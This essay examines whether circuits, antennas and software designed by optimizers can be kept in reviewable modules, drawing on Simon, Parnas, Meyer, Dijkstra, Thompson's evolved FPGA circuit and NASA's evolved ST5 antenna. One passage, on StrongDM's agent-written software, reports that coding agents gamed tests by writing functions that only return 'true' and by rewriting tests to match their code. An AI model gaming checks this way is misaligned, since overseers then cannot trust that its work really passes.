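# Whether AI-designed circuits, devices and software can be kept in parts that people can review

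## Why engineers divide things into parts, and why an optimizer might not

Modularity means building a complicated thing out of parts that people can understand, test or replace mostly one at a time. An aircraft has engines, radios and landing gear, and a different team is responsible for each. A large computer program has separate pieces for storing data, drawing the screen and handling the network. Engineers mostly take this practice for granted, and so do the people who check their work. An inspector can pass or fail the landing gear without knowing much about the radio.

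A growing share of designs now comes from optimizers, which are automatic processes that search for a design that scores well on a stated objective. An optimizer may be an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to candidate designs and keeps the better ones, a trained neural network, or a coding agent, which is a language model that reads, writes and runs code over many steps to finish a software task. Optimizers have produced antennas, radio chips, programs and mathematical proofs. The objective usually concerns what the finished design does. It often omits whether the design is reviewable, meaning that a competent person can judge in the time available whether it does what it should.

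### Near-decomposability and the arithmetic of review

The standard account of why parts help comes from the social scientist Herbert Simon. *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) calls a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature at first varies widely from cubicle to cubicle, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room are at the same temperature, but the rooms still differ from each other. After a few days the whole building is at one temperature.

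Simon concluded from this that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Once the temperature within a room has evened out, one thermometer reading describes the whole room. A table of heat-flow rates between every two cubicles describes this mathematically. If the cubicles are listed room by room, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and no number outside the blocks is bigger than some small number ε. The smaller ε is, the less accuracy is lost by studying one room at a time.

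Dividing an artifact into groups of parts reduces the number of interactions a reviewer has to consider. If an artifact has 100 parts and any part may affect any other, a reviewer who wants to rule out bad interactions has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs to consider. If the same parts are sorted into ten groups of ten that meet only at defined boundaries, each group contains 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and the groups themselves form another 45. The total is then 10 × 45 + 45 = 495, a tenth as many. For 1,000 parts, the undivided count is 499,500, and the count with groups of ten inside groups of ten is 4,995. The undivided count, n(n − 1)/2, grows with the square of the number of parts, while the nested count, 5(n − 1) when n is a power of ten, grows linearly.

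Pairs are a crude measure, since some faults arise only when three parts interact, and 100 parts form 161,700 triples. A more serious caveat is that the reviewer never checks the 4,500 pairs whose parts are in different groups. The reviewer instead makes 45 checks at the boundaries between groups, which is enough only if parts in different groups interact nowhere else. If the artifact only appears to have ten groups, the skipped pairs still need checking, and the reviewer may not find out until something breaks.

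### Information hiding, interfaces and contracts

The arithmetic doesn't determine where the boundaries should go. The computer scientist David Parnas compared two ways of dividing the same small program in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). The program takes lines of text, produces every circular shift of each line (made by repeatedly moving the first word to the end), and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order.

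The conventional plan follows the flowchart. One module reads the input, one makes the shifts, one alphabetizes, one prints, and a master module runs the others in sequence. All of these modules except the master work directly on the text in memory, where the characters are packed four to a machine word. In Parnas's alternative, a line-storage module holds the text, and the other modules can reach it only by calling functions, such as one that returns the third character of the second word of line seven. If the programmers later decide against packing four characters to a machine word, they must change every module under the flowchart plan, but only the line-storage module under Parnas's.

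Parnas called the principle information hiding. Each module contains a design decision that might change, and the rest of the program does not depend on what was decided. He also thought that a reader could understand the version based on information hiding one module at a time, while the flowchart version made sense only as a whole. He said this was a subjective judgement.

A module is a part of an artifact that people can understand, test or replace mostly without looking inside the other parts. Its interface is everything about it that other parts are allowed to rely on. In this example, that includes the functions and what they return, but not the packing. Coupling is how much a change in one part forces changes in another or alters its behaviour. The flowchart plan couples its modules through the layout of memory, which is easy to miss on a diagram of which functions call which. Parnas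 wrote in his lecture slides *Modularization by Information Hiding* that spreading information around a program in this way creates "almost invisible connections between supposedly independent modules". An artifact is decomposable when it divides into modules whose interactions are few and pass through their interfaces.

Engineers make vague interfaces exact by writing down what each side must provide to the other. A specification is a statement of what an artifact must do, separate from how it does it. A contract is a specification of one module, covering the conditions its inputs must meet and what the module guarantees when they do. In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, Bertrand Meyer (1992) explained the idea with a Paris courier service. The client hands over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pays 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within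 four hours, but has no obligation if the package is too heavy.

In software, the client's obligation becomes a precondition and the courier's becomes a postcondition. A violated precondition means a bug in the calling code, and a violated postcondition means a bug in the routine it called, so a reviewer knows where to look. Meyer added a "No Hidden Clauses" rule, under which the client has no obligations beyond those stated. Optimized designs can break this rule without anyone intending it. For example, the circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a chip in the 1990s relied on physical properties of the chip that no designer would have listed as an input.

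### What a score on behaviour leaves out

Parnas also noted that the programs from his two plans might be identical after assembly into machine code. They would differ only in the forms that people use to change, document and understand them, because the assembled form "need only be used for running". An optimizer typically scores a candidate by running it and measuring what it does, which would give both programs the same score. If the search finds a tangled design that works, the score doesn't favour a tidier one that works equally well.

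That makes tangled designs possible, and they are likely for two reasons. First, nearly decomposable systems are rare among all conceivable systems, "vanishingly few" in Simon's phrase, so a search that doesn't favour them will probably end up with something else. Second, boundaries add overhead. Parnas warned that his preferred design would run much more slowly if every request for a character went through an elaborate procedure call. He proposed a tool to splice the routines together at assembly, and accepted that the modules might then be hard to see in the final code. When a design's score includes speed, size or power consumption, removing a boundary can raise the score.

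Many engineering conventions exist partly to help people understand a design. The clock in a digital chip is one example. A transistor's voltage passes through every intermediate value as it switches, but chip designers prefer to treat the transistor as either on or off. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, a 1995 workshop paper by Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, describes how the clock makes this simplification valid. The clock holds each part of the circuit back until the others have settled, so the in-between voltages never affect the result. Together, the clock and the division into modules keep the designer's abstract model valid, which lets engineers use ordinary methods of analysis. An evolutionary algorithm that tests each candidate on a real chip doesn't use that model, so it can do without these constraints.

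Software has similar rules. Types label each value as a number, a date or a piece of text, so a compiler (the program that translates source code for the machine) can reject a line that adds a date to a name. Layers let a programmer open a file without thinking about the disk. Edsger Dijkstra, in *On the reliability of programs*, wanted programmers to give up the goto statement, which jumps to another place in the program, because a reader has to work out from the static text what the program will do as it runs. These rules also have benefits that don't depend on a reader, since a clock prevents timing errors and type checking catches mistakes. But much of their value is in making a design easier to understand, which a score based on behaviour does not measure.

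None of this proves that optimized designs must be tangled. Simon expected evolution to produce hierarchies because, among possible complex forms, they "are the ones that have the time to evolve". He imagined a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each, which a thief trying combinations blindly would need, on average, fifty billion billion attempts to open. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one by one and needs about 10 × 50 = 500. A search that can keep partial successes is much faster, and a partial success that stays fixed while the rest changes is something like a module.

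A lot therefore depends on whether the task signals when an individual part is right. A score on overall behaviour can rise through small adjustments everywhere without any single part being finished, in which case the search makes progress without producing modules. Thompson and colleagues allowed that modules might help evolution. They expected any such modules to suit the search process and its encoding, the form in which the search represents candidate designs, and thought that they might look radically different from a human designer's. A distinct piece of behaviour might even belong to the circuit as a whole and have no location in it. An evolved circuit could therefore be modular in some sense without having parts that a reviewer could identify and check. Simon also suggested that if important systems exist that are complex without being hierarchic, "they may to a considerable extent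 escape our observation and our understanding".

### Three questions to keep apart

People who disagree about whether an artifact is "understandable" often have different things in mind. It helps to ask separately:

- Can people explain how the inside works?
- Is the behaviour at the interface known and bounded, for every input and condition the artifact will meet in use?
- Can someone change the artifact safely?

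Whether people can explain a part, change it easily and depend on it are separate questions. Parnas's two programs do the same thing at the interface, and a patient reader could explain either, but only the version that uses information hiding is easy to change. An opaque component is one whose inner working nobody can explain, whether or not its behaviour at the interface is well known. An opaque radio filter may be dependable if its response has been measured at every frequency and temperature it will encounter. Engineers could replace it whole but could not adjust it with any confidence. Conversely, source code can be easy to read and still fail on an input nobody considered.

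### Whether testing is enough

Some people think an opaque artifact is acceptable if it has been tested well enough. The software company StrongDM has taken this view close to the extreme. Its chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy (2026), wrote in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that humans on his team must not write or review code. Simon Willison (2026), a developer who had seen a demonstration, called this the "Dark Factory" level of AI adoption, borrowing the name from Dan Shapiro.

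McCarthy conceded that ordinary tests had not been enough. The coding agents took shortcuts, such as writing a function that only returns "true", which passes a narrow test but does nothing useful. An agent could also rewrite a test to match its code. The team turned to complete user stories it calls scenarios, often stored outside the codebase. It can run thousands of them an hour against imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs, and it measures what fraction of the runs would probably satisfy the user. StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the resulting code to the weights of a neural network, with correctness inferred only from externally visible behaviour. The company is describing its own practice, and McCarthy gives no figures for how often the software fails.

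The position is more respectable than its slogans suggest. Under information hiding, most programmers are already expected to use modules without looking inside them, although someone is supposed to know what each module contains. Testing has also never provided certainty. A 1997 course slide from the University of Washington described the best-known objection to testing as accurate "but largely immaterial", since the aim is confidence, even in safety-critical applications, and the better question is how to make testing more rigorous.

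Dijkstra objected that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example in *On the reliability of programs* was the multiplication unit of his university's computer, which worked on 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at 2¹⁴ a second it would take 30,000 years to try each of them once. Since nobody can vouch for such a device as a black box, someone has to study its structure and argue that if certain cases work, the others must too. Large systems are even harder to get right. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with a probability of only about p to the power N, which is 37% for a hundred components at 99% each. Dijkstra concluded that programmers should confine themselves to "intellectually manageable programs", and that a program its author no longer understands will never become reliable.

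Faster hardware has made the example out of date, but the argument still holds. A thousand processors, each doing a billion multiplications a second, could test all 2⁵⁴ cases in about five hours, and Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that trying every member of a finite set of inputs does establish correctness. But the 64-bit numbers now standard give 2¹²⁸ cases, which would take the same processors about ten billion billion years. Understanding has limits too. Dijkstra admitted that the reasoning about structure often becomes excessive, "with the sad result that bugs remain".

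Much of the dispute is about whether the conditions of use resemble those of the test, and whether the interface specifies everything the component depends on, including temperature, timing and the particular chip. Both can be true of a small component with a narrow range of inputs, and testing can then justify considerable trust in it even if nobody can explain how it works. For a large program that strangers will use in ways nobody listed, a reviewer needs an argument that covers the untested cases, and such arguments usually rely on the program's structure. The effect of changes is harder to judge. Test results apply only to the version tested, and a small edit to a tightly coupled artifact can invalidate all of them, but this is much less of a problem for a team that can rerun thousands of scenarios an hour than it would have been for Dijkstra.

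Meyer's contracts also help establish who is responsible for a failure, because a broken condition shows which party is at fault. This assumes that one party wrote the conditions and another accepted them. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026), a commentary on StrongDM's two rules, argues that the approach inverts how people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulatory frameworks are not prepared for it.

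## A circuit evolved on a chip that used the physics of the chip

Adrian Thompson's experiment at the University of Sussex produced a circuit that depended on properties of its chip no designer would have listed. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes the experiment as the first case in which evolution worked directly on the configuration of a field programmable gate array, or FPGA. An FPGA is a chip that contains a grid of small cells. The bits in an on-chip memory determine what each cell computes and where its inputs come from, so a user can change the circuit by loading new bits from a computer.

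### The chip, the task and the score

The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, which has 64 × 64 cells, and Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of it. Each cell connects to its neighbours to the north, east, south and west. A cell can compute any Boolean function of two inputs, such as AND or OR, or act as a multiplexer, a switch in which one input selects which of two others to pass on. Each of its four outputs carries either the cell's own result or a signal arriving from another side. All connections run one way, so no configuration can join two outputs and damage the chip. Thompson could therefore load random configurations onto real hardware.

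The encoding simply listed the configuration bits of the 100 cells one after another. Each cell had 18 bits, for a total of 1,800, which allows 2¹⁸⁰⁰ configurations, or about 10⁵⁴².

The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor as a timer, but Thompson supplied neither. One cycle of the waves lasts 1 or 0.1 milliseconds, about five orders of magnitude longer than the few nanoseconds a cell takes to respond. According to Thompson, many people thought the task could not be done.

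The search was a fairly ordinary genetic algorithm. It began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. In each generation it copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, often splicing two parents together and flipping 2.7 bits per string on average. To score a string, the computer loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second tones, five at each frequency, in random order. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage over each tone. The score was:

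fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

A circuit therefore scored well if its average output voltage differed a lot between the two tones, in either direction. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂, which are almost equal (1/30,730.746 and 1/30,527.973), so that a circuit that simply passed its input to its output would score zero. With both constants at 1, small measurement effects gave these useless circuits a slight advantage, and the search got stuck on them. Earlier experiments had failed because the score only measured whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. Using the average voltage rewarded very small improvements, but it did not reward getting any particular part of the circuit right.

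Each evaluation took five seconds. Testing fifty circuits in each of 5,000 generations required 250,000 evaluations, or about fourteen and a half days, which fits the two to three weeks that Thompson reports.

### Gates that stopped doing logic

The best circuit in the first random population held its output at 5 volts whatever the input, and scored above zero only because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying the input. But the high part of the copied wave carried an oscillation faster than the chip can make logic transitions, so the gates were already doing something other than logic.

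A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that its output normally goes all the way to a high or a low voltage. Feedback loops can disrupt this, so digital designers let them act only at set moments, such as the ticks of a clock. Thompson's search let loops run freely, and a configuration that relied on in-between voltages could score as well as any other.

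Thompson wrote that the output waveforms at generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 2,800 the circuit had swapped which tone produced the high output. The formula allowed this because it used an absolute value. The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and there was no visible change after that. Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the result. Its output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts with no delay that he could see on an oscilloscope.

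### Cells that mattered without a wire

The final wiring was full of feedback paths and had no evident modules. Thompson was not surprised, since nothing in the encoding favoured modules. His explanation fits the argument that tidy designs are rare among possible ones, although a single run with no comparison can't establish it. Other evolved circuits from the period looked similar. *On Evolvable Hardware*, a review by Gordon and Bentley, mentions an oscillator that Thompson had evolved earlier in simulation, in which a graph-partitioning algorithm found no significant modules. *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (1998), by Thompson's Sussex colleague Paul Layzell, discusses a loudspeaker crossover that John Koza's group evolved. An engineer would build separate filters for the tweeter and the woofer, but the evolved circuit had many connections between the two sides.

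To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson first traced every path through wires and cells that could lead to the output. Only about half of the circuit was on such a path. He then used a program to clamp cells, fixing their outputs at a constant 0 or 1. The program chose a cell and a value at random, clamped the cell and ran a longer test than the search had used. If performance fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise, it left the clamp in place and tried another.

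This procedure failed in one corner of the circuit. Clamping each cell there reduced performance too little for the test to detect, but the combined loss was noticeable once all of them were clamped. Thompson had to intervene by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time for occasional spikes. People who approve changes one at a time could likewise miss harm that builds up across them.

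By Thompson's count, the circuit used 32 cells. Some of the cells that he could not clamp without affecting the circuit had no path to the output, and he shaded these grey in his diagram. Clamping a grey cell in the top-left corner had only a small effect, either unwanted pulses in the output or a slight delay when the tone changed. Clamping the one at the bottom right severely degraded the circuit, even though none of its neighbours used its result. Two live signals did pass across that cell, however. Thompson suggested that the grey cells might act through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

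A reviewer with only the wiring diagram would have deleted the grey cells as useless, because the diagram didn't show how they affected the circuit.

### How the circuit measures a pulse

Thompson and Layzell went back to the circuit and published an analysis in 1999, after what Gordon and Bentley describe as months of work. They thought that the right tools for such a circuit sometimes had more in common with neuroscience than with electronics, and listed these tactics:

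- probing internal signals, and testing under abnormal conditions such as unusual inputs, temperatures or supply voltages
- applying mathematics to whatever parts of the circuit allow it
- simulating the circuit
- rebuilding it from different components
- monitoring its power consumption
- picking up its electromagnetic emissions with a radio receiver
- examining its ancestors in the evolutionary run
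- comparing it with slightly different circuits in the same population

The output was always clearly high or low, which suggested that some of the circuit might be understood as logic. Thompson and Layzell assumed for the moment that every cell was an ordinary logic gate, drew the logic diagram, and divided it into parts A, B and C.

Parts A and B contain feedback loops and many gates in which a single input can fix the output, just as a 0 on either input of an AND gate makes its output 0. Whenever the circuit's input is high, a cascade of these gates breaks every loop in A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in A and B reach fixed values and hold them until the input falls. Part C is built around a multiplexer. While B is static, the multiplexer's output feeds back to itself after about 9 nanoseconds. This loop can oscillate briefly but tends to settle, and it supplies the output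 of the whole circuit.

In tests with single pulses, the output changes only when the input falls, and it reaches the correct value within 200 nanoseconds of the fall. That value depends on how long the input was high, not on how long it was low. The high half of the wave lasts 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz. It is odd that the output reflects the length of the pulse, because the gates are static for more than 99.9% of that time.

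Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity. Power consumption fell to its idle level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin one at a time. This sometimes disrupted the circuit or stopped it working, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still telling pulses apart. None of these signals changed during the pulse. In case very brief pulses were circulating unseen, they built a detector from two cells on the chip, and it found none.

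Thompson and Layzell simulated the circuit with many different time delays and stray capacitances, but none of the simulations could tell the tones apart. A version made from separate multiplexer chips, with similar relative delays, also failed.

They found a better clue in the circuit's ancestors. The output of the first ancestor that responded to frequency was low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two had identical logic diagrams, because the mutations had only changed things like where a cell took an input that it didn't use.

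The final circuit works in a related way. When the input falls, part A begins to oscillate in one of two patterns, and parts B and C convert the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell reproduced this stage in simulation. The stage depends on the exact delays of the connections from A to B and C, and the grey cells all lie on or next to those connections. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells.

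They never found out how the length of the pulse determines the pattern in which part A starts. They ruled out circulating pulses, heating of the chip by its own activity, and metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1. They guessed that some unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. If so, the silicon contained the kind of timer that Thompson had deliberately left out.

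### Answering questions without a functional decomposition

Thompson and Layzell argued that engineers can answer the questions that matter for using an evolved system even though it may have no functional decomposition, meaning a division into subsystems with separate roles. Their main example was long-term reliability. Even simple dynamical systems can behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change, and a five-second test would miss such a change. But in this circuit, every high half-cycle of the input forces the gates back into the same static state, so problems are very unlikely to build up from one cycle to the next. Dijkstra wanted this kind of argument, which covers untested cases by reasoning from the structure.

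I think the claim is right but narrower than it first appears. The argument was possible because much of the circuit turned out to be readable as logic, and parts A, B and C do have roles of a sort. But the argument covers only the gates. Information about the length of the pulse gets through the static state, so something else in the chip must be carrying it, and the reset argument cannot rule out that this unknown effect changes as the chip ages. The analysis is also slow, and few engineers could spend months on 32 cells.

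For critical uses, Thompson and Layzell suggested putting a complex circuit inside a simpler error-recovery mechanism that would reset the circuit when it detected a failure, and that engineers might be able to verify formally. This seems more practical, provided that someone can specify how to recognize a failure from outside the circuit.

### Temperature, other chips and popular retellings

During evolution the chip's case was at about 31°C, give or take five degrees. At that temperature the final circuit gave a steady high output above 4.5 kHz and a steady low output below 1.6 kHz, which left a comfortable margin around the two test tones. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. Both changes shifted the response enough that one of the tones produced brief pulses to the wrong voltage. The circuit worked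 perfectly over the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, which Layzell called small by conventional standards.

The circuit's performance also depended on where it was placed on the chip. When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip, the previously best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness. Another member of the population was within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Thompson and Layzell later reported that the circuit also did worse on a second, nominally identical chip.

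Retellings have made the story more dramatic. *Artificial evolution looks an awful lot like the natural kind* (2007), a blog post, quotes a version in which the circuit used 37 gates and had five disconnected cells, and disabling any one of the five stopped it from telling the tones apart. Thompson's paper gives 32 cells, and describes one grey cell with a severe effect and others with small effects. In some versions, the disconnected cells also communicate by magnetic fields. Thompson had suggested electromagnetic coupling only as a possibility. The 1999 analysis explained the cells' influence through time delays, but did not settle how a neighbouring cell alters a delay.

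People also confuse this circuit with the "evolved radio", a separate experiment that Bird and Layzell reported in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. That experiment used a board of switches and plug-in components instead of an FPGA. Layzell had built the board because test equipment cannot reach the inside of an FPGA. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the aim was to evolve an oscillator without capacitors, and that the search produced a radio receiver with a nearly perfect score. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), the receiver was passing the hum of a nearby computer to the oscilloscope.

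Other groups have seen the same dependence on physical conditions. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports that the frequencies of oscillators evolved on FPGAs varied with temperature and from one piece of silicon to another. *Evolution in Materio* describes a tone discriminator evolved in a liquid crystal display. The discriminator stopped working if the experimenters reloaded the same configuration, but two or three more generations of evolution made it work again.

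### Making the search face varied conditions

As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing every candidate circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit could score well only by working on all of them. He called the resulting apparatus the Evolvatron, according to Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*.

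According to Gordon and Bentley, Thompson listed the conditions that affected the tone discriminator, including temperature, power supply, packaging, output load and position on the chip, and set limits for each. He then continued evolving the final population on five FPGAs held at those limits. Some robustness emerged in four out of five cases.

In a later experiment, Thompson and Layzell again rewarded robustness and provided a 6 MHz clock signal that the circuit could use or ignore. The evolved circuit used it. A purely digital simulation of the design behaved exactly like the hardware, so the circuit no longer relied on anything the digital model leaves out. It still produced many transient signals, and Thompson hypothesized that evolution can find circuits that have the robustness of digital designs but that human designers would not consider.

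Rewarding robustness made the circuit's interface more dependable but did not require its internal design to be readable. The internal design became easier to study because an engineer can look at any signal in a simulation without disturbing it. However, being easier to study does not mean the circuit is divided into modules.

Varying the test conditions has not always worked. Miller and Thomson, whose work Gordon and Bentley also review, tried to evolve a circuit for multiplying three-bit numbers by testing it on part of the table of correct answers. The circuit did not generalize to the rest of the table, even when they drew a new random sample of rows every generation. An analogue circuit's response may change smoothly with temperature, so testing it at the highest and lowest temperatures can tell an engineer something about how it behaves in between. Testing some rows of a multiplication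 table reveals much less about the others, because a correct answer in one row doesn't guarantee a correct answer in the next.

### Attempts to revive the method

Research on this kind of evolution largely stopped around 2000. Later accounts cited slow evaluation and poor scaling, but Whitley and colleagues attributed much of the decline to the loss of the chip. Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, and manufacturers stopped documenting the bitstream, the file of bits that configures an FPGA. Research resumed after engineers reverse-engineered the bitstream of a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40.

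Whitley and colleagues put one hand-made oscillator on four iCE40 chips of the same model and measured frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz. They then evolved an oscillator to match a target frequency. On two other chips, the evolved oscillator produced no measurable output, and on a third it ran at a completely different frequency, about 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero, and after refrigeration the circuit took several minutes to start. These effects were worse than any Thompson reported for the tone discriminator.

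They were still working on the tone discriminator itself when they wrote. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* later reported succeeding by mapping the old Xilinx design onto an iCE40.

Other recent work uses clockless circuits without trying to explain how they work. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) evolves networks of gates whose nanosecond dynamics are not perfectly repeatable even when the input is the same. *Massively Parallel Reinforcement Learning with a Chaotic Reconfigurable Clockless Chip* (2026) uses the chaotic dynamics of an ordinary FPGA to compute.

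### The case for removing the constraints

Thompson argued that human designers need modules and clocks because they cannot solve the coupled equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. An unconstrained search that measures real hardware has no equations to solve, so it can use everything the components do. Thompson thought his circuit took significantly less silicon than a human design would need, though he conceded that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". *Explorations in design space* (Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum, 1999) argues more generally that conventional methods never consider most possible circuits, and that evolution can reach some of the circuits they miss.

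A rival group at Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory wanted evolution to work with larger building blocks, which would shrink the search. Thompson replied that coarser blocks can leave fewer small improvements for the search to follow, and in the extreme reduce it to guessing. Both sides had a point, because a good set of blocks is hard to choose and rules out anything they can't express, while a search over individual bits quickly comes to need a lot of computation. *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) argues that evolutionary search has to be run in full again for each new circuit, and that the encoding grows with the circuit's complexity. It instead uses a trained network to set the gates.

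The tone discriminator shows that a very small unconstrained circuit can do something that people thought impossible with those parts, but it's much weaker evidence that engineers should build circuits this way. Whitley and colleagues, who favour the method, acknowledge that most evolved circuits come from simulation, because manufacturers need designs that work on every copy of a chip.

Dependence on a particular chip can be useful when the purpose is to correct that chip's flaws. Whitley and colleagues cite a project that used a genetic algorithm to adjust clock timing after manufacture, and Gordon and Bentley describe how evolution tuned mobile phone filters to compensate for variations in cheap components. Engineers had already designed the filter circuit, and evolution only adjusted its settings.

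## Evolved antennas and AI-designed radio chips

Thompson's circuit depended on couplings that its wiring diagram did not show. Optimizers have also designed antennas and the metal structures inside radio chips. Many of these designs look as strange as Thompson's circuit, but engineers have put them to use with much less trouble. Signals enter and leave such a device at a few known places, and radio engineers can specify exactly what should happen there and measure whether it does.

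### What the Space Technology 5 antenna had to do

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission consisted of three satellites, each about half a metre across, that took measurements in the Earth's magnetosphere. They went into space on 22 March 2006, according to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, and carried antennas that an evolutionary algorithm had designed. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, listed the requirements as they stood early in the project. The antenna had to:

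- transmit at 8,470 MHz and receive at 7,209.125 MHz
- keep its voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR) below 1.2 when transmitting and below 1.5 when receiving
- have a gain of at least 0 dBic at every angle from 40° to 80° off its axis, all the way round
- weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a space 15.24 cm wide and 15.24 cm high

An antenna that is badly matched to its feed line reflects part of the signal. The reflected wave interferes with the outgoing one, which makes the voltage vary along the line, and the VSWR is the ratio of the highest voltage to the lowest. A VSWR of 1 means no reflection. At 1.2 the antenna reflects about 0.8% of the power, and at 1.5 it reflects 4%. Gain is the strength of an antenna's signal in one direction relative to that of an imaginary antenna that radiates a circularly polarized wave equally in all directions. At 0 dBic the two signals are equally strong,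 and at 3 dBic the real antenna's signal has about twice the power.

The list limits the antenna's size and weight but doesn't otherwise specify its shape. This freedom was useful because it is hard to get a wide beam and two well-separated frequencies from one small antenna.

### Two encodings and two scores

The engineers made one large decision themselves, based on their experience with wire antennas. They fixed the general form as four identical arms, each turned 90° from the next. The search designed one arm, and the software copied it three times.

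They wrote two genetic algorithms with different encodings. In one, each candidate was a small program in the style of Logo, a language children use to steer a drawing turtle. A "forward" command added a straight wire of a given length and thickness, and "rotate" commands changed the direction of the next wire. The program was a tree, and the arm branched wherever the tree did. The other encoding was a list of the coordinates of each bend. It allowed no branches, and a four-segment arm took twelve numbers.

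The branching algorithm tried to make this score as small as possible:

F = (VSWR term) × (gain term) × (outlier term)

The VSWR term multiplied the values at the two frequencies. It added a penalty for values above 1.15 when transmitting or 1.25 when receiving, both stricter than the mission required, and gave no credit for going below 1.1. For the other two terms, the software sampled the gain at 5° intervals in about 800 directions. The gain term was 1 plus a tenth of the total shortfall below 0.5 dBic. The outlier term was 1 plus 0.1 for each direction in which the gain was below 0.01 dBic.

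An antenna with nothing wrong would therefore score 1.1 × 1.1 × 1 × 1 = 1.21. If the gain in one direction fell to −0.5 dBic, the gain and outlier terms would each rise to 1.1, and the score would worsen to about 1.46. The non-branching algorithm used a simpler score that penalized gains below 3 dBic at the two frequencies and did not include VSWR.

To allow for manufacturing errors, the branching algorithm simulated each antenna several times with small random changes to the joint angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst result. Antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies. Thompson's proposal to test each circuit on about ten chips had the same purpose, but varying a simulated antenna costs much less than maintaining a rack of hardware.

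The simulations treated the satellite as an infinite sheet of metal, which saved time. Lohn and colleagues then checked the best designs against a sheet the size and shape of the satellite's top, and built and tested prototypes of two of them. They reported on one prototype, which they measured in a chamber that absorbs stray reflections.

### How the evolved antenna compared with the conventional one

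The Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, which had won the contract to supply the mission's antennas, designed a quadrifilar helix, which has four wires wound in a spiral. Lohn and colleagues compared it with an evolved antenna, a small branching tangle of bent wire. They described the evolved antenna as "organic-looking" and said an expert would be unlikely to design it.

The team's statements about the comparison vary. In a 2004 award entry, Lohn, Hornby and Linden wrote that the human-designed helix antenna did not meet the mission requirements and the evolved one did, but the abstract they included calls the antennas "comparable in performance". In 2011, Hornby, Lohn and Linden wrote that both evolved antennas had outperformed the helix.

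The 2003 paper helps to explain the difference. Besides the requirements, NASA had issued a "desired" gain pattern that rose to 2 dBic at 80° off the axis and 4 dBic at 90°. The mission's managers were willing to accept an antenna that came closer to this pattern, and the contractor designed the helix to do so. The managers accepted the helix even though it did not strictly meet the required pattern. The evolutionary algorithm did not use the desired pattern.

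The evolved antenna had a gain of 2 to 4 dB over a wider range of angles than the helix, and Lohn and colleagues estimated that it took three person-months to reach a first prototype, compared with five for the helix. But its gain fell steeply within 20° of the axis, where the mission did not need gain, and the antenna was slightly difficult to make without automated wire-bending and soldering machines. The prototype's VSWR was also slightly above the limits. Lohn and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that proper matching would eliminate it, so their description of the antenna as fully compliant rests partly on a prediction.

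The evolved antenna also combined functions that conventional designs often keep separate. It needed no phasing circuit to time the signals to its wires and no matching network to join it to its feed line. This removed two steps from design and manufacture, but it also left no separate part to adjust if the match was slightly off. The proposed remedy was a simple length of transmission line, or small changes at the feed point, which would leave the evolved shape largely unchanged.

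Even the program that encoded the antenna was hard to read. Two rotations are enough to set the angle between two wires, but the evolved program sometimes used as many as a dozen in a row.

### Changing the score instead of the antenna

The satellites' planned orbit changed during flight-qualification testing, which changed the antenna requirements. The team adjusted the fitness function, left most of the algorithms as they were, and evolved new antennas instead of trying to work out which bends to alter.

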